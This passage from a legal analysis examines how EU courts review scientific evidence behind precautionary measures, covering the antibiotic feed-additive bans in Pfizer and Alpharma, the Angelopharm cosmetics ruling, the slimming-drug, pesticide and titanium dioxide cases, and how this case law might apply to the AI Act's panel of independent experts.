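The Council did not visibly do this for bacitracin zinc. The recital (the part of the regulation's preamble that explains the decision) says that resistance "could" pass from animals to people and that the medicine's effectiveness "should therefore be preserved". It gives no limit, numerical or verbal, so a reader has to infer one from the ban. A stated limit would have let the court check whether the Council's conclusion followed from its own standard. The judges did not insist on one, which allowed the Council to leave its most important premise unstated.

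### As thorough as circumstances allow

A full assessment may take years of research, and the precautionary principle would be of little use if the law always required one. The court therefore allowed an institution to act without a full assessment, "at very short notice if necessary", where measures appear essential given the level of risk the institution has decided not to accept. The institution must weigh whether to wait for better research or act on what it has.

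An institution that acts early still needs a risk assessment. In paragraph 162 of *Pfizer* and paragraph 175 of *Alpharma*, the judges required one that is as thorough as possible in the circumstances. It must be reliable and cogent enough for the decision-makers to understand the scientific question, judge whether the risk exceeds what they will accept, and choose a suitable measure. An institution under time pressure may be excused for missing studies, but its assessment must still meet this standard.

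The court did not say which circumstances count, and the antibiotics cases are an awkward precedent. The deadline in those cases came from Sweden's terms of accession, not from how fast resistance was spreading. The scientific committee was firmly convinced that any risk from virginiamycin would not materialise before a full assessment was complete. A working group of scientists was due to report in mid-1999, and Alpharma argued that the institutions should have waited for it.

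The best argument for acting rather than waiting is that antibiotic resistance is very hard to undo. In paragraph 334 of *Pfizer*, the judges called it "a virtually irreversible phenomenon". If the Council waited and the Danish scientists were right, it could not restore a medicine that no longer worked. If it acted and they were wrong, the ban could be lifted through the Commission's review, although Pfizer and Alpharma would have lost sales in the meantime.

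The court also relied partly on irreversibility to reject most of Pfizer's arguments about how serious the harm was. Pfizer said that Danish doctors were treating the relevant infections successfully. The judges replied that resistance was a worldwide problem and that the institutions had to assess the risk for the whole Community. Pfizer said that new antibiotics could deal with any resistance to streptogramins, but the judges thought the institutions could choose to keep as many treatments available as possible. The fact that these infections mainly threatened people with weak immune systems did not help Pfizer either, because those patients need particular protection.

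The court pointed to three studies that the institutions had relied on regarding the disputed link between the additive and resistance in people. It found no manifest error in the institutions' conclusion, but did not decide whether Pfizer's scientists or Denmark's had the better case.

### Why the assessment is a procedural guarantee

Because of this restraint, the court treated the assessment as a safeguard for the companies as well as a scientific exercise. In *Alpharma*, the Court of First Instance observed that the precautionary principle lets institutions seriously harm people's legally protected positions on the basis of incomplete knowledge. Institutions have broad discretion in doing so, and where the facts are complex, that discretion extends "to some extent" to establishing the facts.

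The judges balanced this discretion against the procedural guarantees and the duty of careful examination in paragraph 14 of *Technische Universität München*. They concluded from this that a scientific risk assessment "carried out as thoroughly as possible" was an important procedural guarantee, meant to make precautionary measures scientifically objective and to prevent arbitrary ones.

When the relevant facts are scientific and uncertain, an institution carries out its duty of careful examination through a scientific risk assessment. It needs both competent experts and an orderly account of the hazard, the exposure, the probable harm and the gaps in the evidence.

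Pfizer could not show that virginiamycin was harmless, and the court did not require it to. Segnana explains that the institutions had to show that they had assessed the risk as thoroughly as possible and that the assessment gave them enough scientific indications to conclude that the additive was a risk to human health. A company can win by showing that either requirement was not met, even if nobody knows whether its product is safe.

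The requirement is slightly more than procedural, because the report an institution commissions must contain evidence that supports the conclusion.

### Why the microscope needed certainty

In *Technische Universität München*, the authorities could refuse the customs exemption only if they had established "for certain" that a Community microscope was equivalent. Eleven years later, the Council could ban an antibiotic while scientists still disagreed about its risks. The duty of careful examination was the same in both cases, and the required level of certainty differed mostly because of the legislation.

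The customs rules made the exemption the starting point, so if the authorities could not establish equivalence, the university paid nothing.

The directive on feed additives made the manufacturer bear some of the uncertainty that the customs rules had placed on the authorities. Farmers could use only additives that the Community had authorised, and it could authorise an additive only if there were no "serious reasons concerning human or animal health" for restricting it to medical or veterinary use. The institutions could withdraw an additive that stopped meeting this condition, which could happen before anyone had proved harm.

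The wording is only part of the explanation. The clause that the institutions used against virginiamycin referred to an additive that presented a "danger" to human health, which sounds more like an established fact. But the judges said they would interpret the directive in the light of the Treaty and the precautionary principle. No comparable principle favoured collecting customs duty on microscopes. If the directive had expressly required proof of harm, the judges would have had much less room to interpret it this way.

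A specialist could have checked the microscope in 1983, but the spread of antibiotic resistance depended on what bacteria, farmers and doctors would do over many years. Requiring certainty about the microscope gave the Commission more work, while requiring it about antibiotics would have prevented the Commission from acting at all.

### Evidence that arrives later

Research continues while a case is in court. The judges in *Alpharma* therefore held that a company can challenge an assessment only if it appears wrong on the facts and law that "were or should have been available" to the institutions when they adopted the measure.

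A company cannot overturn a ban just because a reassuring study appears a year later, and an institution cannot use evidence it found afterwards to justify a ban that had no support when it was adopted. The words "should have been" mean that if officials overlooked a published study that a careful search would have found, the court can treat them as if they had known about it.

For instance, the US Food and Drug Administration's *Virginiamycin Risk Assessment Available for Review and Comment* (2004) announced a draft estimate of the risk that people would catch infections resistant to Synercid because farmers used virginiamycin. The draft reached no firm conclusion on whether using streptogramins in animals contributed to such infections, let alone by how much. Pfizer might have found this useful in 1998, but the draft came too late to affect whether the ban had been lawful. New evidence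 may still give the institutions a reason to review a measure, and Regulation 2821/98 provided for a review.

An institution can bind itself by publishing guidelines on how it will use its discretion, and the court will then check whether it has followed them. The companies relied on draft guidelines from October 1998 and on the Commission's communication of February 2000, but neither was binding when the ban was adopted. The Commission had not adopted or published the draft, and the communication came more than a year after the ban. The judges nevertheless used the communication as a description of the law in 1998, because the Commission had said that the document partly described its existing practice.

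### A general ban and no right to a hearing

Alpharma learned of the planned ban from a trade federation on 5 November 1998, six weeks before the Council adopted it. On 9 November it obtained a copy of the draft from a Belgian member of the committee of national officials considering it. Alpharma wrote letters, sent scientific opinions and asked for a hearing. It met Commission staff twice, and they said they would take its comments into account.

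Alpharma argued that the institutions had breached its rights of defence. The court applied the usual rule that the right to be heard does not cover general measures. The regulation was general because it affected farmers, feed producers and any company that might make bacitracin zinc in future, as well as Alpharma.

Both companies had standing to sue. Each had applied in 1998 for a new authorisation of its additive, in a procedure that gave it certain guarantees, and the ban had ended or at least suspended that procedure. This set them apart from everyone else the regulation affected. Being the only producer was not enough to give them standing. The judges saw no contradiction in letting Alpharma challenge the regulation while denying it a right to be heard before the Council adopted it.

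The result is hard on a sole producer, because a general ban affects it much as an individual decision would. The duty of careful examination partly compensates for this. Alpharma could not insist on a hearing, but it could complain that the institutions had ignored relevant evidence, including evidence it had sent them.

### Two invented cases

Suppose a company uses modified yeast to make and sell an enzyme that helps cows digest grass. An official proposes a ban because the yeast might also produce an unknown allergen that ends up in milk. Chemists have looked for new proteins in the milk and found none, and nobody has explained how an allergen would get there. No one has ruled it out, but the same is true of almost any new product. The risk is conjecture, so a ban would be unlawful however worried the official was.

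Suppose a company sells a wax that keeps apples fresh. A laboratory finds that heating the wax releases a compound that damages rats' kidneys. One team detects the compound in baked apples, but another does not. No one has fallen ill, and no one can estimate how many people might. The Commission has a hazard, a plausible way for people to be exposed to it, and some data on both. It could restrict the wax if it considered the risk unacceptable, even though the studies conflict.

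The Commission might still lose if it acted too soon. If a test by a third laboratory could settle the disagreement in two weeks, and the damage appeared only after years of eating baked apples, an assessment without that test would hardly be as thorough as circumstances allowed. If a single portion could cause the damage, the Commission would not have to wait for the test.

A harder case is a second wax that is chemically similar to the first but that no one has tested. Bacitracin zinc was in a roughly similar position. The court accepted that the institutions could use what they knew about other antibiotics to adopt a common policy against additives that doctors also used, and could ban bacitracin zinc without a committee opinion on that product. Evidence about related products can therefore support a finding of risk, but how strongly depends on whether the products are alike in the property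 that causes the harm. A wax that looks like the first but releases different compounds when hot would be a poor comparison.

### Is the test too vague to constrain anyone?

Critics can fairly say that the authority controls most of the test. It chooses how much risk to accept, and the less it accepts, the less evidence it needs. It also has a large say in how urgent the matter is, which affects how thorough its assessment must be. If scientists consider the harm unlikely, the authority can still defend its measure by arguing that the harm would be severe.

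In *Precaution, Science and Jurisprudence*, Forrester and Hanekamp (2006) make a related complaint about the virginiamycin ban. They suggest that policymakers show respect for scientific opinion, but that policy will drive their final assessment of the risk. Forrester had represented Pfizer in court, so he was not a neutral observer, but the outcomes give the objection some support. The institutions won one case after departing from their scientific committee's opinion, and won the other although even the Swedish report had called the information too scarce.

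Segnana replies that politicians should decide whether society accepts an uncertain risk, because scientists have no democratic mandate to do so. In his view, the court still prevents abuse by requiring the institutions to base their decision on scientific data that others can identify and check.

This is a good reply to the claim that the test constrains nobody. The ban on the cow enzyme would fail whatever threshold was chosen, because there is no evidence to compare with it. An institution that has evidence must still show who assessed it, what they found and how the findings support its conclusion. Judges are sometimes prepared to find that an institution has not done enough, as they did in the bird traders' case in 2013.

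The reply is weaker once an institution has some respectable evidence and has assessed it competently. The test then does little to stop the institution from acting on a small risk, particularly if the harm would be grave and permanent. A company challenging the measure will usually do better to look for gaps in the assessment than to argue that the institution was too cautious.

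## When expert advice must be sought and when it may be rejected

A missing expert opinion is the easiest gap to find in an institution's examination. In 1990 the Commission banned an ingredient of a hair-loss treatment without consulting its own scientific committee on cosmetics, and in 1994 the Court of Justice declared the ban invalid for that reason.

### A ban without an expert opinion

*Angelopharm GmbH v Freie Hansestadt Hamburg* (1994), a European Court of Justice case, concerned Setaderm, a product that Angelopharm had sold since 1983 for hereditary hair loss. Germany's Federal Health Bureau suspected that one ingredient, 11 alpha OHP, affected male hormones, and in 1985 Germany banned it from cosmetics. Angelopharm sued. The Hamburg administrative court appointed an expert, who reported in October 1990 that the substance did not endanger health and had no demonstrable effect on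 hair growth. By then a Commission directive had extended the ban to the whole Community, so the Hamburg court asked the Court of Justice whether the directive was valid.

The cosmetics legislation provided for consultation of the scientific committee "at the initiative of the Commission or of a Member State". This could mean either that the committee gave an opinion only if one of them asked for it, or that it always had to give an opinion and one of them had to start the process. The Commission, Germany and the United Kingdom argued for the first reading. The Court found that comparing the language versions did not settle the point, so it considered the committee's purpose instead.

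The Commission's admissions decided the case. It conceded that it could not assess whether a substance was harmful. Long after it had adopted the ban, it could not tell the Court why 11 alpha OHP was dangerous or evaluate the Hamburg expert's findings in the time the Court gave it. The other committee in the procedure consisted of officials. Only the scientific committee had members qualified in medicine, toxicology, biology and chemistry, so the Court held that the Commission had to consult that committee in every case. The Commission had consulted it about other substances in the same directive but not about 11 alpha OHP, so the Court declared the directive's ban on that substance invalid.

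The Commission had also argued that it needed advice only before allowing a substance, not before banning one. The Court answered that the Commission may not ban a substance that cannot be regarded as dangerous in light of the latest research. The committee therefore protects manufacturers from needless bans as well as consumers from harmful products.

*Angelopharm* settled only the meaning of one unclear sentence, not what happens when legislation doesn't mention experts. But the reasoning extends to that situation, because an authority that cannot tell whether a substance is dangerous has no basis for banning it. *Taking Reasoning Seriously* (Paskalev, 2012) finds the general duty to take scientific advice in *Pfizer*. In *Pharos SA v Commission of the European Communities* (1999), the European Court of Justice had already allowed the Commission to ask a scientific committee for a further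 opinion in a complex and sensitive case, although the legislation did not mention one.

An institution's own scientists can supply the knowledge that the Commission lacked in *Angelopharm*. But *Pfizer* also requires independent advice, and people who are preparing a decision are not independent of it.

### Going around the committee

The legislation on feed additives let the institutions withdraw an additive without a committee opinion. In *Alpharma* the Court of First Instance limited this freedom, holding that where the facts are particularly complex, the institutions may act without an opinion from the committee set up to advise them "only in exceptional circumstances and where there are adequate guarantees of scientific objectivity" (paragraphs 209 and 213).

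The Council had no committee opinion on bacitracin zinc and still won, so the exception has some practical use. It also applies outside emergencies, since the Council's deadline came from Sweden's accession terms. But the Council did have the committee's work on virginiamycin and other expert bodies' reports on antibiotics in feed. An institution that had only its own officials' opinions in place of the committee's would probably lose.

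Angelopharm won and Alpharma lost largely because the legislation in their cases differed. The Court interpreted the cosmetics directive as making consultation compulsory, so the failure to consult was enough to invalidate the ban, and the Court did not have to consider whether the Commission had other good evidence. Consultation on feed additives was optional, so the judges could consider the evidence used in its place.

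### The committee's opinion on virginiamycin

In the virginiamycin case, by contrast, the institutions had a scientific opinion but disagreed with its conclusion. The Commission had sent Denmark's evidence to the Scientific Committee on Animal Nutrition, which replied on 10 July 1998. The committee found no new evidence that resistance would pass to people and compromise the future use of medicines. It also concluded that the Danish data "do not justify the immediate action taken by Denmark" (quoted in Paskalev).

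The parties disagreed about how much weight this opinion carried. Pfizer accepted that it was not binding but complained that the institutions had reached the opposite conclusion. Two industry federations that supported Pfizer argued that it was binding. They relied on the Court of First Instance's *Case T-120/96* (1998), in which the drug company Lilly had successfully challenged the Commission's refusal to list a veterinary substance after a favourable committee opinion. At the other extreme, the Council told the court that nothing the committee wrote could influence the Council's view, because the committee advised the Commission.

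The Court of First Instance rejected the extreme positions of both Pfizer and the Council. The judgment in Lilly's case did not help Pfizer, because the rules there had made timely consultation a precondition for a Commission proposal. The Council had to answer for the committee's analysis, because it had not asked for its own assessment and had endorsed a Commission proposal that rested mainly on that analysis.

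The judges then divided the work between the expert committee and the institution. The institution asks the factual questions it needs answered, and the committee replies with a reasoned analysis of the facts in the light of current knowledge. Even if the institution agrees with the opinion, it must then judge how much the opinion proves by checking whether the reasoning is complete, coherent and relevant.

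If the institution disagrees with the committee's opinion, it must give specific reasons, compare them with the committee's findings and explain why it is not following them. The scientific level of those reasons must be "at least commensurate" with that of the opinion (paragraph 199). The institution can rely on a further opinion from the same committee, or on other evidence at least as strong as the opinion it is rejecting. If it rejects only part of the opinion, it can also rely on the parts it accepts.

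The Council relied mostly on the parts of the committee's analysis that it accepted. In its regulation, it acknowledged the committee's conclusion that virginiamycin posed no immediate danger to public health in Denmark. It then summarised several points from the analysis, including the remaining uncertainty, and concluded that the evidence was sufficient to find a risk. The Council also relied on a Danish study that had arrived after the committee reported, and on recommendations from international, European and national bodies. It decided to withdraw every feed antibiotic that doctors also used, or that was known to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics that doctors used.

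The court was satisfied because the Council had departed from the opinion to protect human health, the only aim that could justify doing so, and had taken account of the committee's reasoning. Pfizer suspected that the real motives were the deadline and alarm in the media. The judges accepted that the deadline might have been an additional incentive, but found no evidence that it was the main reason, or that press coverage had influenced the risk assessment. They remarked that a new scientific opinion can be useful in such a case, but did not require one.

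### Scientific and democratic legitimacy

The court also gave a constitutional reason for letting the institutions disagree with their experts. The Commission's use of public power is legitimate because the European Parliament exercises political control over the Commission. The committee's members had scientific legitimacy but no democratic mandate or political responsibility, and the court held that scientific legitimacy "is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority" (paragraph 201).

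Voters do not elect the Commission either, so its democratic credentials are weaker than the passage suggests. The argument still holds as a comparison, because Parliament can force the Commission to resign, but nobody can vote out a toxicologist for setting the acceptable level of risk too high.

Paskalev adds a reason unrelated to democracy. A careful scientist who lacks evidence of an effect will usually decline to assert it, but a regulator with the same evidence must still choose whether to act. His example, taken from the legal scholar Elizabeth Fisher, is the Southwood Working Party, which gave the British government early advice on mad cow disease. The group warned that it was dealing with unknowns, that the disease was not known to pass to humans and that more research was necessary. Officials took this to mean that the risk was low. If experts' conclusions automatically became policy,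 their reluctance to assert an unproven risk would be treated as reassurance that they had never meant to give.

None of this lets an institution settle factual questions as it pleases, because accountability to Parliament does not help it estimate how likely resistance is to spread.

*Expertise as Justification* (Weimer and Pisani, 2016) describes two models of how EU administration justifies itself. In the first, expert advice supplies the facts to which the Commission applies the legislation, leaving the Commission little discretion. In the second, advice is one contribution to a wider deliberation, and the Commission may depart from it if it gives reasons. Paragraph 201 follows the second model, but the requirement for commensurate scientific reasons restores much of the first.

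### The charge of selective science

The critics think the court allowed the institutions to pick the science they liked. Forrester and Hanekamp argue that authorities in doubt may find it easier to ban a product than to weigh its risks properly against its benefits and the harm of losing something useful. Both had an interest in the subject. Forrester was Pfizer's counsel, and Hanekamp had co-written a report on antibiotic growth promoters for a Dutch foundation.

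In *Arbitrary and Capricious*, Marchant and Mossman (2005) titled their case study of the antibiotics "Ignoring Scientific Advice". Marchant is a law professor and Mossman a health physicist, and the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, supported their research. They argue that the EU courts have applied the precautionary principle so inconsistently that each ban based on thin evidence becomes a precedent for banning anything else.

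Their heading is unfair to the Council, which used the committee's analysis extensively. A better complaint is that it rejected the committee's conclusion. Paskalev acknowledges that this can look like cherry-picking, but replies that the court guarded against it by testing the Council's reasoning without redoing the science. The judges asked whether the Council had distorted the committee's findings, and then whether the Council's conclusions could follow from the evidence. Their judgment runs to 519 paragraphs, compared with about 50 in *FEDESA*, an earlier and much more deferential judgment on hormones in livestock.

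Other scholars disagree about whether the resulting test is lax or strict. Paskalev quotes Joseph Corkin, who thought the court required so little evidence that institutions could usually make their rules "review-proof". Damian Chalmers thought the burden of proof was unbearable, and Fisher feared that it would stop institutions from reacting to the unexpected. Paskalev answers that the institutions kept a wide choice of outcomes but had to meet strict demands on their reasoning.

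The institutions' later conduct fits Chalmers's view better than Corkin's. Paskalev wrote in 2012 that they had effectively never departed from their advisers since. Weimer and Pisani found that EU decision-makers kept justifying decisions about risk almost exclusively in scientific terms. This is poor evidence of a licence to ignore experts. But an authority that is afraid to contradict its advisers leaves decisions to people who, in the court's view, have no mandate to make them.

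The critics have a stronger objection to how easily the Council met the standard in this case. The committee's opinion covered the "immediate and longer-term risk", so the Council could not say that its advisers had considered only the present. Nor did the Council have a rival assessment of virginiamycin. An institution can reach a commensurate scientific level much more easily if it can count the committee's own analysis towards it. The Council can still be defended on the ground that it and the committee mostly agreed about what was known and unknown, and disagreed about whether to act before finding out more. That was for the Council to decide. If it had contradicted the committee's finding and claimed that resistance was already spreading from chickens to Danish patients, it would have needed much better evidence.

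### The AI Act's scientific panel

The AI Office's counterpart to these committees is a panel of independent experts. Article 68 of the AI Act provides for the panel, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the detailed rules. The panel advises on systemic risks and on how to classify and evaluate models. It can also send the AI Office a qualified alert, which is a reasoned warning about a model.

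The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest* (2025) set the panel's size at 60 members, the maximum the regulation allows. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the Commission appointed the members on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms.

The Commission selects panel members from people who answer a public call. Members need up-to-date scientific, technical or "sociotechnical" expertise in AI or its effects, and the panel should also cover fundamental rights, equality and the sectors that use AI. It should include one to three nationals of each EU country and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, if suitable people apply and the panel still covers the relevant fields. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries, with no exception for missing expertise. A full panel can therefore have at most 12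 members from other countries, including the United States, Britain and China.

Panel members serve in a personal capacity. During their term they may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that might reasonably seem to compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and keep the declaration up to date. The secretariat, which the AI Office runs jointly with the Commission's Joint Research Centre, publishes these declarations with the members' names and CVs.

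These rules are fairly strict about current jobs but cover other ties less fully. They do not expressly exclude someone who left an AI company the month before, or whose university laboratory depends on a company's grant. The declaration should reveal such ties, and the secretariat must then manage the conflict. If it let a former employee of one company lead the work on a competitor's model, the competitor could argue that the examination was not objectively impartial.

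An alert requires votes from a simple majority of all the panel's members, however many take part, so a full panel needs 31 votes. Members can start work on an alert without a request from the AI Office.

### Would the panel pass the microscope test?

The microscope experts fell short because nothing in the file showed that any of them knew the university's fields of research or had consulted someone who did. On paper, the new panel does far better. Anyone can read its members' CVs, and the Commission must take expertise into account when it chooses a rapporteur and two contributors for a task. The panel can also gather evidence at hearings with outside stakeholders, and the secretariat must publish the hearings' conclusions.

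But a court would look at the particular decision, not at the panel's general quality. If an alert warned that a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, a panel of fifty excellent computer scientists and no virologist would be in much the same position as the microscope group, unless it could prove that it had consulted a virologist. The nationality rules and the ban on ties with providers make such gaps in expertise more likely, since many of the people who know the most advanced models best work for the companies that build them or live outside Europe. The ban is justified despite this, because a company could easily challenge an alert written by its competitor's staff. The limit on foreign members is harder to defend on scientific grounds.

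A majority vote does not make up for a lack of expertise. Most of the 60 members will not be specialists in any given danger. If the panel obtains a company's confidential documents through the AI Office, only the rapporteur and contributors may see them, so most members may have to rely on their colleagues' account when they vote. The regulation also allows the panel to adopt rules under which members who do not object count as agreeing. An alert passed that way would meet the formal requirement, but the silence of 31 members would add little to its value as evidence. The Commission's best evidence in court would be a record of what the three specialists knew, which tests they examined and whom they consulted.

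### If the AI Office disagrees

The panel's alerts do not bind the AI Office, which must evaluate each one and decide whether to take it further. The court's instructions in *Pfizer* for reading an expert opinion fit this task well. The Office should check that an alert is complete, coherent and relevant before relying on it, and should consider the outvoted members' views even when the majority is large. In *Commission of the European Communities v CEVA Santé Animale SA* (2005), the European Court of Justice faulted a lower court for not explaining why the Commission should have followed one committee's opinion when other opinions differed.

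Pfizer complained that Denmark's scientific file was incomplete when the Danish ban took effect. The court replied that it was reviewing the Community's own assessment, which was independent of Denmark's. By the same reasoning, the Commission could defend a restriction that began with a weak alert if it had investigated the model properly itself.

The rule about commensurate reasons matters most when the panel is reassuring and the Commission wants to act anyway. Suppose the panel reports that tests of a model are inconclusive, but that nobody has shown it gives an untrained person real help with a weapon. The Commission could accept this and still decide that, with so many lives at stake, inconclusive tests are not good enough. It would be disagreeing about how much risk to tolerate, much as the Council did. To declare that the model does give such help, it would need evidence at least as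 strong as the panel's, such as a sound evaluation of its own, newer research or a second opinion from the panel.

If the Commission acted without consulting the panel, *Alpharma* would be the closest precedent. The AI Office has technical staff who evaluate models, so the Commission would be harder to fault for lacking expertise than it was over the hair-loss ingredient. It would still need to explain what was exceptional about the case and where its independent scientific advice came from. A good evaluation by outside specialists might be enough.

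The rules are weakest when the panel issues an alert and the AI Office takes no measures. The Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act, and if it decides not to, it closes the alert. The regulation does not expressly require the Office to explain that decision, which is strange, because it does require reasons when the Office refuses a national authority's request for the panel's help or the panel's own request for a company's documents. *Pfizer* is of limited use here, because the company was challenging a measure that harmed it, and closing an alert harms no provider. The panel's members would struggle to bring a case. The duty of careful examination still applies, and the Office would be wise to record its scientific reasons, because if it later wanted to restrict the same model, the provider's lawyers would ask why it had closed the alert.

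## Why later precautionary measures were upheld or annulled

The test that EU judges now apply to scientific evidence comes from a merger case about drinks packaging. In 2001 the Commission stopped Tetra Laval, the leading maker of drinks cartons, from buying Sidel, which made plastic-bottle machines. The Commission predicted that Tetra would use its strength in cartons to push customers towards Sidel's machines. The Court of First Instance annulled the decision, and the Commission appealed, arguing that the judges had replaced its economic judgment with their own.

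### What the evidence has to do

In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), the Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal. It accepted that the Commission has discretion in economic matters, but held that judges must still review how the Commission interpreted its data. They must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it contains everything needed to assess a complex situation, and whether it can support the conclusions (paragraph 39).

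In *Spain v Lenzing* (2007), the Court of Justice linked this test to the duty of careful examination. Lenzing, an Austrian fibre maker, complained that the Spanish authorities had given a competitor state aid by being too patient about its unpaid debts. The Commission largely disagreed, reasoning that a private creditor would have been just as patient. The Court upheld the annulment of that finding. It repeated the *Tetra Laval* test, warned judges not to substitute their own economic assessment for the Commission's, and recalled the procedural guarantees from the microscope case. The General Court has since used the same test for scientific evidence.

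In *ECB v Crédit lyonnais* (C-389/21 P, 2023), the Court of Justice held that the General Court had replaced the European Central Bank's (ECB's) view of a risk with its own without showing that the ECB's was manifestly wrong. French banks must pass part of the money in certain savings accounts to a state institution, the Caisse des dépôts. Crédit lyonnais asked the ECB to ignore these sums when calculating how much capital the bank needed. The ECB agreed for 66 percent of them and refused for the rest, because it feared that in a crisis savers might withdraw their money before the Caisse returned the sums it held, forcing the bank to sell other assets at a loss. The General Court annulled the refusal in 2021 because it thought the ECB had not justified this fear, but the Court of Justice restored the refusal on appeal.

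### Slimming drugs and unchanged data

Two months after its *Pfizer* judgment, the Court of First Instance annulled a precautionary measure in *Artegodan v Commission* (2002). The case concerned amphetamine-like drugs that doctors had long prescribed for obesity. Patients lost two to five kilograms in short treatments, but a study had linked appetite suppressants to a usually fatal disease of the lung arteries. In 1996 the EU's committee on medicines accepted the link but still thought the drugs' benefits outweighed their risks, and it asked only for changes to the product information. In 1999 the committee reversed its opinion, and in March 2000 the Commission ordered national authorities to withdraw the drugs.

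No new evidence about the drugs had emerged in the meantime. The committee considered the risks unchanged and relied on the same weight-loss data as before, but it had changed its criterion for success and now required a drug to keep weight off in the long term. The Commission attributed this change to a new consensus among doctors.

The court put the burden of proof on the authority, because each company had already shown that its product was safe and effective when it obtained its licence. The burden is not heavy, because the authority does not have to resolve the scientific uncertainty. It needs "solid and convincing evidence" that raises reasonable doubts about a medicine (paragraph 193). But the doubts must normally come from new data. A change of criterion is not enough by itself, even if the medical profession agrees with it. The court also read the guidelines that supposedly recorded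 this consensus and found that they did not contain the criterion.

This rule looks strange for medicine. The committee had known in 1996 that patients regained the weight as soon as treatment stopped. If doctors later decided that such brief weight loss was hardly worth a risk of fatal disease, a new trial would have added little. The court answered that licences come up for renewal every five years and that authorities can suspend a medicine in an emergency. It also allowed an exception for an authority that admits in detail that its earlier assessment was wrong. The Commission could not rely on this exception because it insisted that the 1996 decision had been correct.

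*Artegodan* is weaker authority on evidence than its frequent citation suggests. In 2003 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment solely because the Commission lacked the power to withdraw these national licences. It did not rule on whether new data were needed. Artegodan later sued for damages and lost because the breach was not serious enough.

### Two pesticide rulings on the same day

In 2013 the Commission restricted several insecticides that threatened bees. BASF challenged the restrictions on fipronil, and Bayer and Syngenta challenged those on three neonicotinoids, insecticides that spread through the whole plant, including its nectar and pollen. The General Court decided both cases on 17 May 2018. BASF won most of its case, and Bayer and Syngenta lost theirs.

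In *BASF Agro* (T-584/13), the General Court annulled most of the restrictions on fipronil because the Commission had not compared the consequences of restricting it with those of leaving it unrestricted. The Commission's own 2000 communication on the precautionary principle calls for such a comparison, and the Commission admitted that it had not made one. The court treated the comparison as part of proportionality, a principle that applies throughout EU law. The annulment was of little practical benefit to BASF because fipronil's approval had expired in 2017.

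In *Bayer CropScience* (T-429/13), the General Court explained that an authority comparing action with inaction need only find out the likely good and bad effects of each, economic or otherwise, and take them into account. It does not have to quantify them or commission a formal economic study. The Court found that the Commission had met this requirement for the neonicotinoids.

The assessment missing in the fipronil case mattered to the substance of the restriction. Officials cannot know whether a restriction will help bees unless they consider what farmers will spray instead. Comparing the restricted product with its likely substitutes takes little effort and can change the conclusion.

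The legislation determines which effects of a measure an authority may weigh. In *Artegodan* the judges held that decisions to license or withdraw medicines must rest only on public health, so the companies' lost sales could not justify keeping the drugs on the market, although patients' needs could. Pesticide law also aims to improve farm production. But *Aurelia Stiftung v European Commission* (2025), a judgment of the General Court of the European Union, cites an earlier case for the rule that protecting health and the environment takes precedence over economic considerations, even if some traders suffer substantial losses. BASF won because the Commission had not weighed any effects at all, but a company will seldom win by showing that the authority gave its losses too little weight.

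Bayer and Syngenta also challenged the scientific assessment. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticides, had found high risks to bees from some uses and gaps in the data on others. It had a short deadline, and its new guidance on testing for harm to bees was not yet final. The companies argued that the Commission should have waited for the final guidance. The judges accepted that more time might have produced a fuller assessment, but they left it to the Commission to decide whether to wait or act.

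The courts also upheld limits on spraying leaves, although EFSA had assessed only treated seeds and granules. The Commission had reasoned that the substances move through the plant in much the same way however the farmer applies them.

The Commission had to prove that the neonicotinoids no longer met the conditions for approval and, unlike in the slimming drug litigation, it could cite new studies. In 2021 the Court of Justice dismissed Bayer's appeal (C-499/18 P) and confirmed, in line with *Pfizer*, that precautionary measures need not wait for an exhaustive risk assessment.

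### Titanium dioxide

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment in paint, toys and many other products. In 2016 the French health and safety agency proposed that the EU classify it as a presumed cause of cancer when inhaled. The following year the Committee for Risk Assessment of the European Chemicals Agency supported a milder classification, as a *suspected* cause. The Commission adopted the milder classification in 2019 for powders containing at least 1 percent of particles no wider than 10 micrometres. Such a classification identifies a hazard without banning the substance, but companies must label the powder accordingly, and other restrictions may follow.

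The dispute was over how the committee had estimated lung overload in the Heinrich study, on which it relied heavily. In that study, rats developed lung tumours after inhaling titanium dioxide dust. Such a study is useful only if the animals' lungs could still clear the dust, because tumours may otherwise result from the overload. Estimating the overload requires the volume of the dust, which is its mass divided by its density. The committee used the density of single particles, but titanium dioxide particles clump together, and the gaps in a clump make it less dense. If clumping halved the density, for example, the same mass of dust would fill twice the volume. The committee might therefore have badly underestimated the overload and trusted a study it should have set aside.

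In 2022 the General Court annulled the classification for two reasons. It found a manifest error in how the committee had assessed the study. It also held that the legislation required a substance to have an "intrinsic property" of causing cancer, which titanium dioxide did not have because the harm came from the quantity of dust in the lungs.

France and the Commission appealed, and Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised the Court of Justice to side with them. *Titanium Dioxide* (Kila, 2025), an analysis from a law firm that advises industry, quotes her as writing that "the courts are not scientists and cannot become scientists". Ćapeta conceded that the committee had not clearly explained its choice of density, but she thought this did not prove that the committee had overlooked the clumping. In her view, the classification should stand unless the Commission's choice was scientifically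 impossible.

On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice dismissed the appeals. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025), explains that the General Court had nevertheless exceeded its powers by deciding for itself the scientific question of whether the committee's density value was appropriate.

The Court agreed, however, that the committee had failed to consider all the relevant factors. Kila quotes the key passages. An authority must be able to show the judges that it "actually exercised" its discretion by considering everything relevant (paragraph 107). The committee's opinion did not show that it had considered clumping when it chose the density (paragraph 121), and scientific uncertainty did not excuse the omission (paragraph 123). The Court also accepted the General Court's description of the overload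 calculation as decisive, rejecting the argument that no single piece of evidence can be decisive when the method is to weigh all the evidence.

The Court of Justice did not rule on whether titanium dioxide has an intrinsic property of causing cancer. The General Court had dealt with that question only for completeness, so its narrow reading of "intrinsic property" has been neither confirmed nor overturned.

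The ruling is a narrower win for industry than Kila suggests. Kila presents it as significant because authorities can no longer use scientific uncertainty as an excuse, but the Court did not find that the pigment is safe or that the committee's density figure was wrong. The committee could choose the same density again if it explained why clumping made no difference.

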